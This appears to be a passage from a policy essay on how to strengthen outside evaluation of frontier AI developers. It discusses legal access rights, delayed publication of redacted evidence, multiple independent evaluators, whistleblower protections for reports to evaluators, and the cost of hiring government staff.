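Money does not seem to have been METR's main constraint, since it took no fee from Anthropic and still could not publish its best evidence. Public funding would help new evaluators start and would remove one source of pressure, but an evaluator with a government grant still needs a company to share its files.

A legal right of access would apply to companies that would never invite an evaluator as well as to those that do. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and models, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside American companies. But a government team with access to several leading developers would be an attractive target for spies, and an administration could use its findings against a company it disliked. Strict limits on who may see the material, and a right to challenge decisions in court, would reduce these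 risks without giving the company control of the inquiry.

Access alone would not inform the public. A duty to publish everything would give competitors the methods Anthropic wants to protect, which could speed up the AI race. Lawmakers could instead let a neutral official rule on each redaction and require publication of the withheld evidence after perhaps a year. By then, a developer improving at the pace METR estimated would have much stronger models, and the old figures would be less useful to its rivals. Congress could also read the full METR assessment in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

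Several evaluators are better than one if they examine the same evidence and report separately, because a company would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one group's opinion. It is not clear that Anthropic's current evaluators do this, since SecureBio specializes in biological risk and METR was studying the speed of research. The benefit also depends partly on who assigns the evaluators, because a company that picks them all can drop the most critical one.

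Whistleblowers can reveal problems that evaluators do not know to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with power to act. It does not protect them if they report to a private evaluator such as METR. Extending the protection to reports made to accredited evaluators would let researchers speak to them with less fear, whatever the facts of Korbak's case. Companies would need some protection in return, for example a rule that evaluators keep what they hear confidential until they have checked it.

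Governments could also hire more people who understand the models. Five full-time evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $10 million a year at $400,000 each, less than Anthropic took in during an hour and a half of the third quarter. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the companies want the same people and can offer more, as RCA did when it hired the FCC's chief engineer in 1936. Banning evaluators from working for a developer for a year or two after leaving would reduce such moves, though it might also put off good candidates. A larger federal centre would do little for the public if its staff still answered to the White House and published nothing. Congress could give its director a fixed term and set a deadline for releasing each result.
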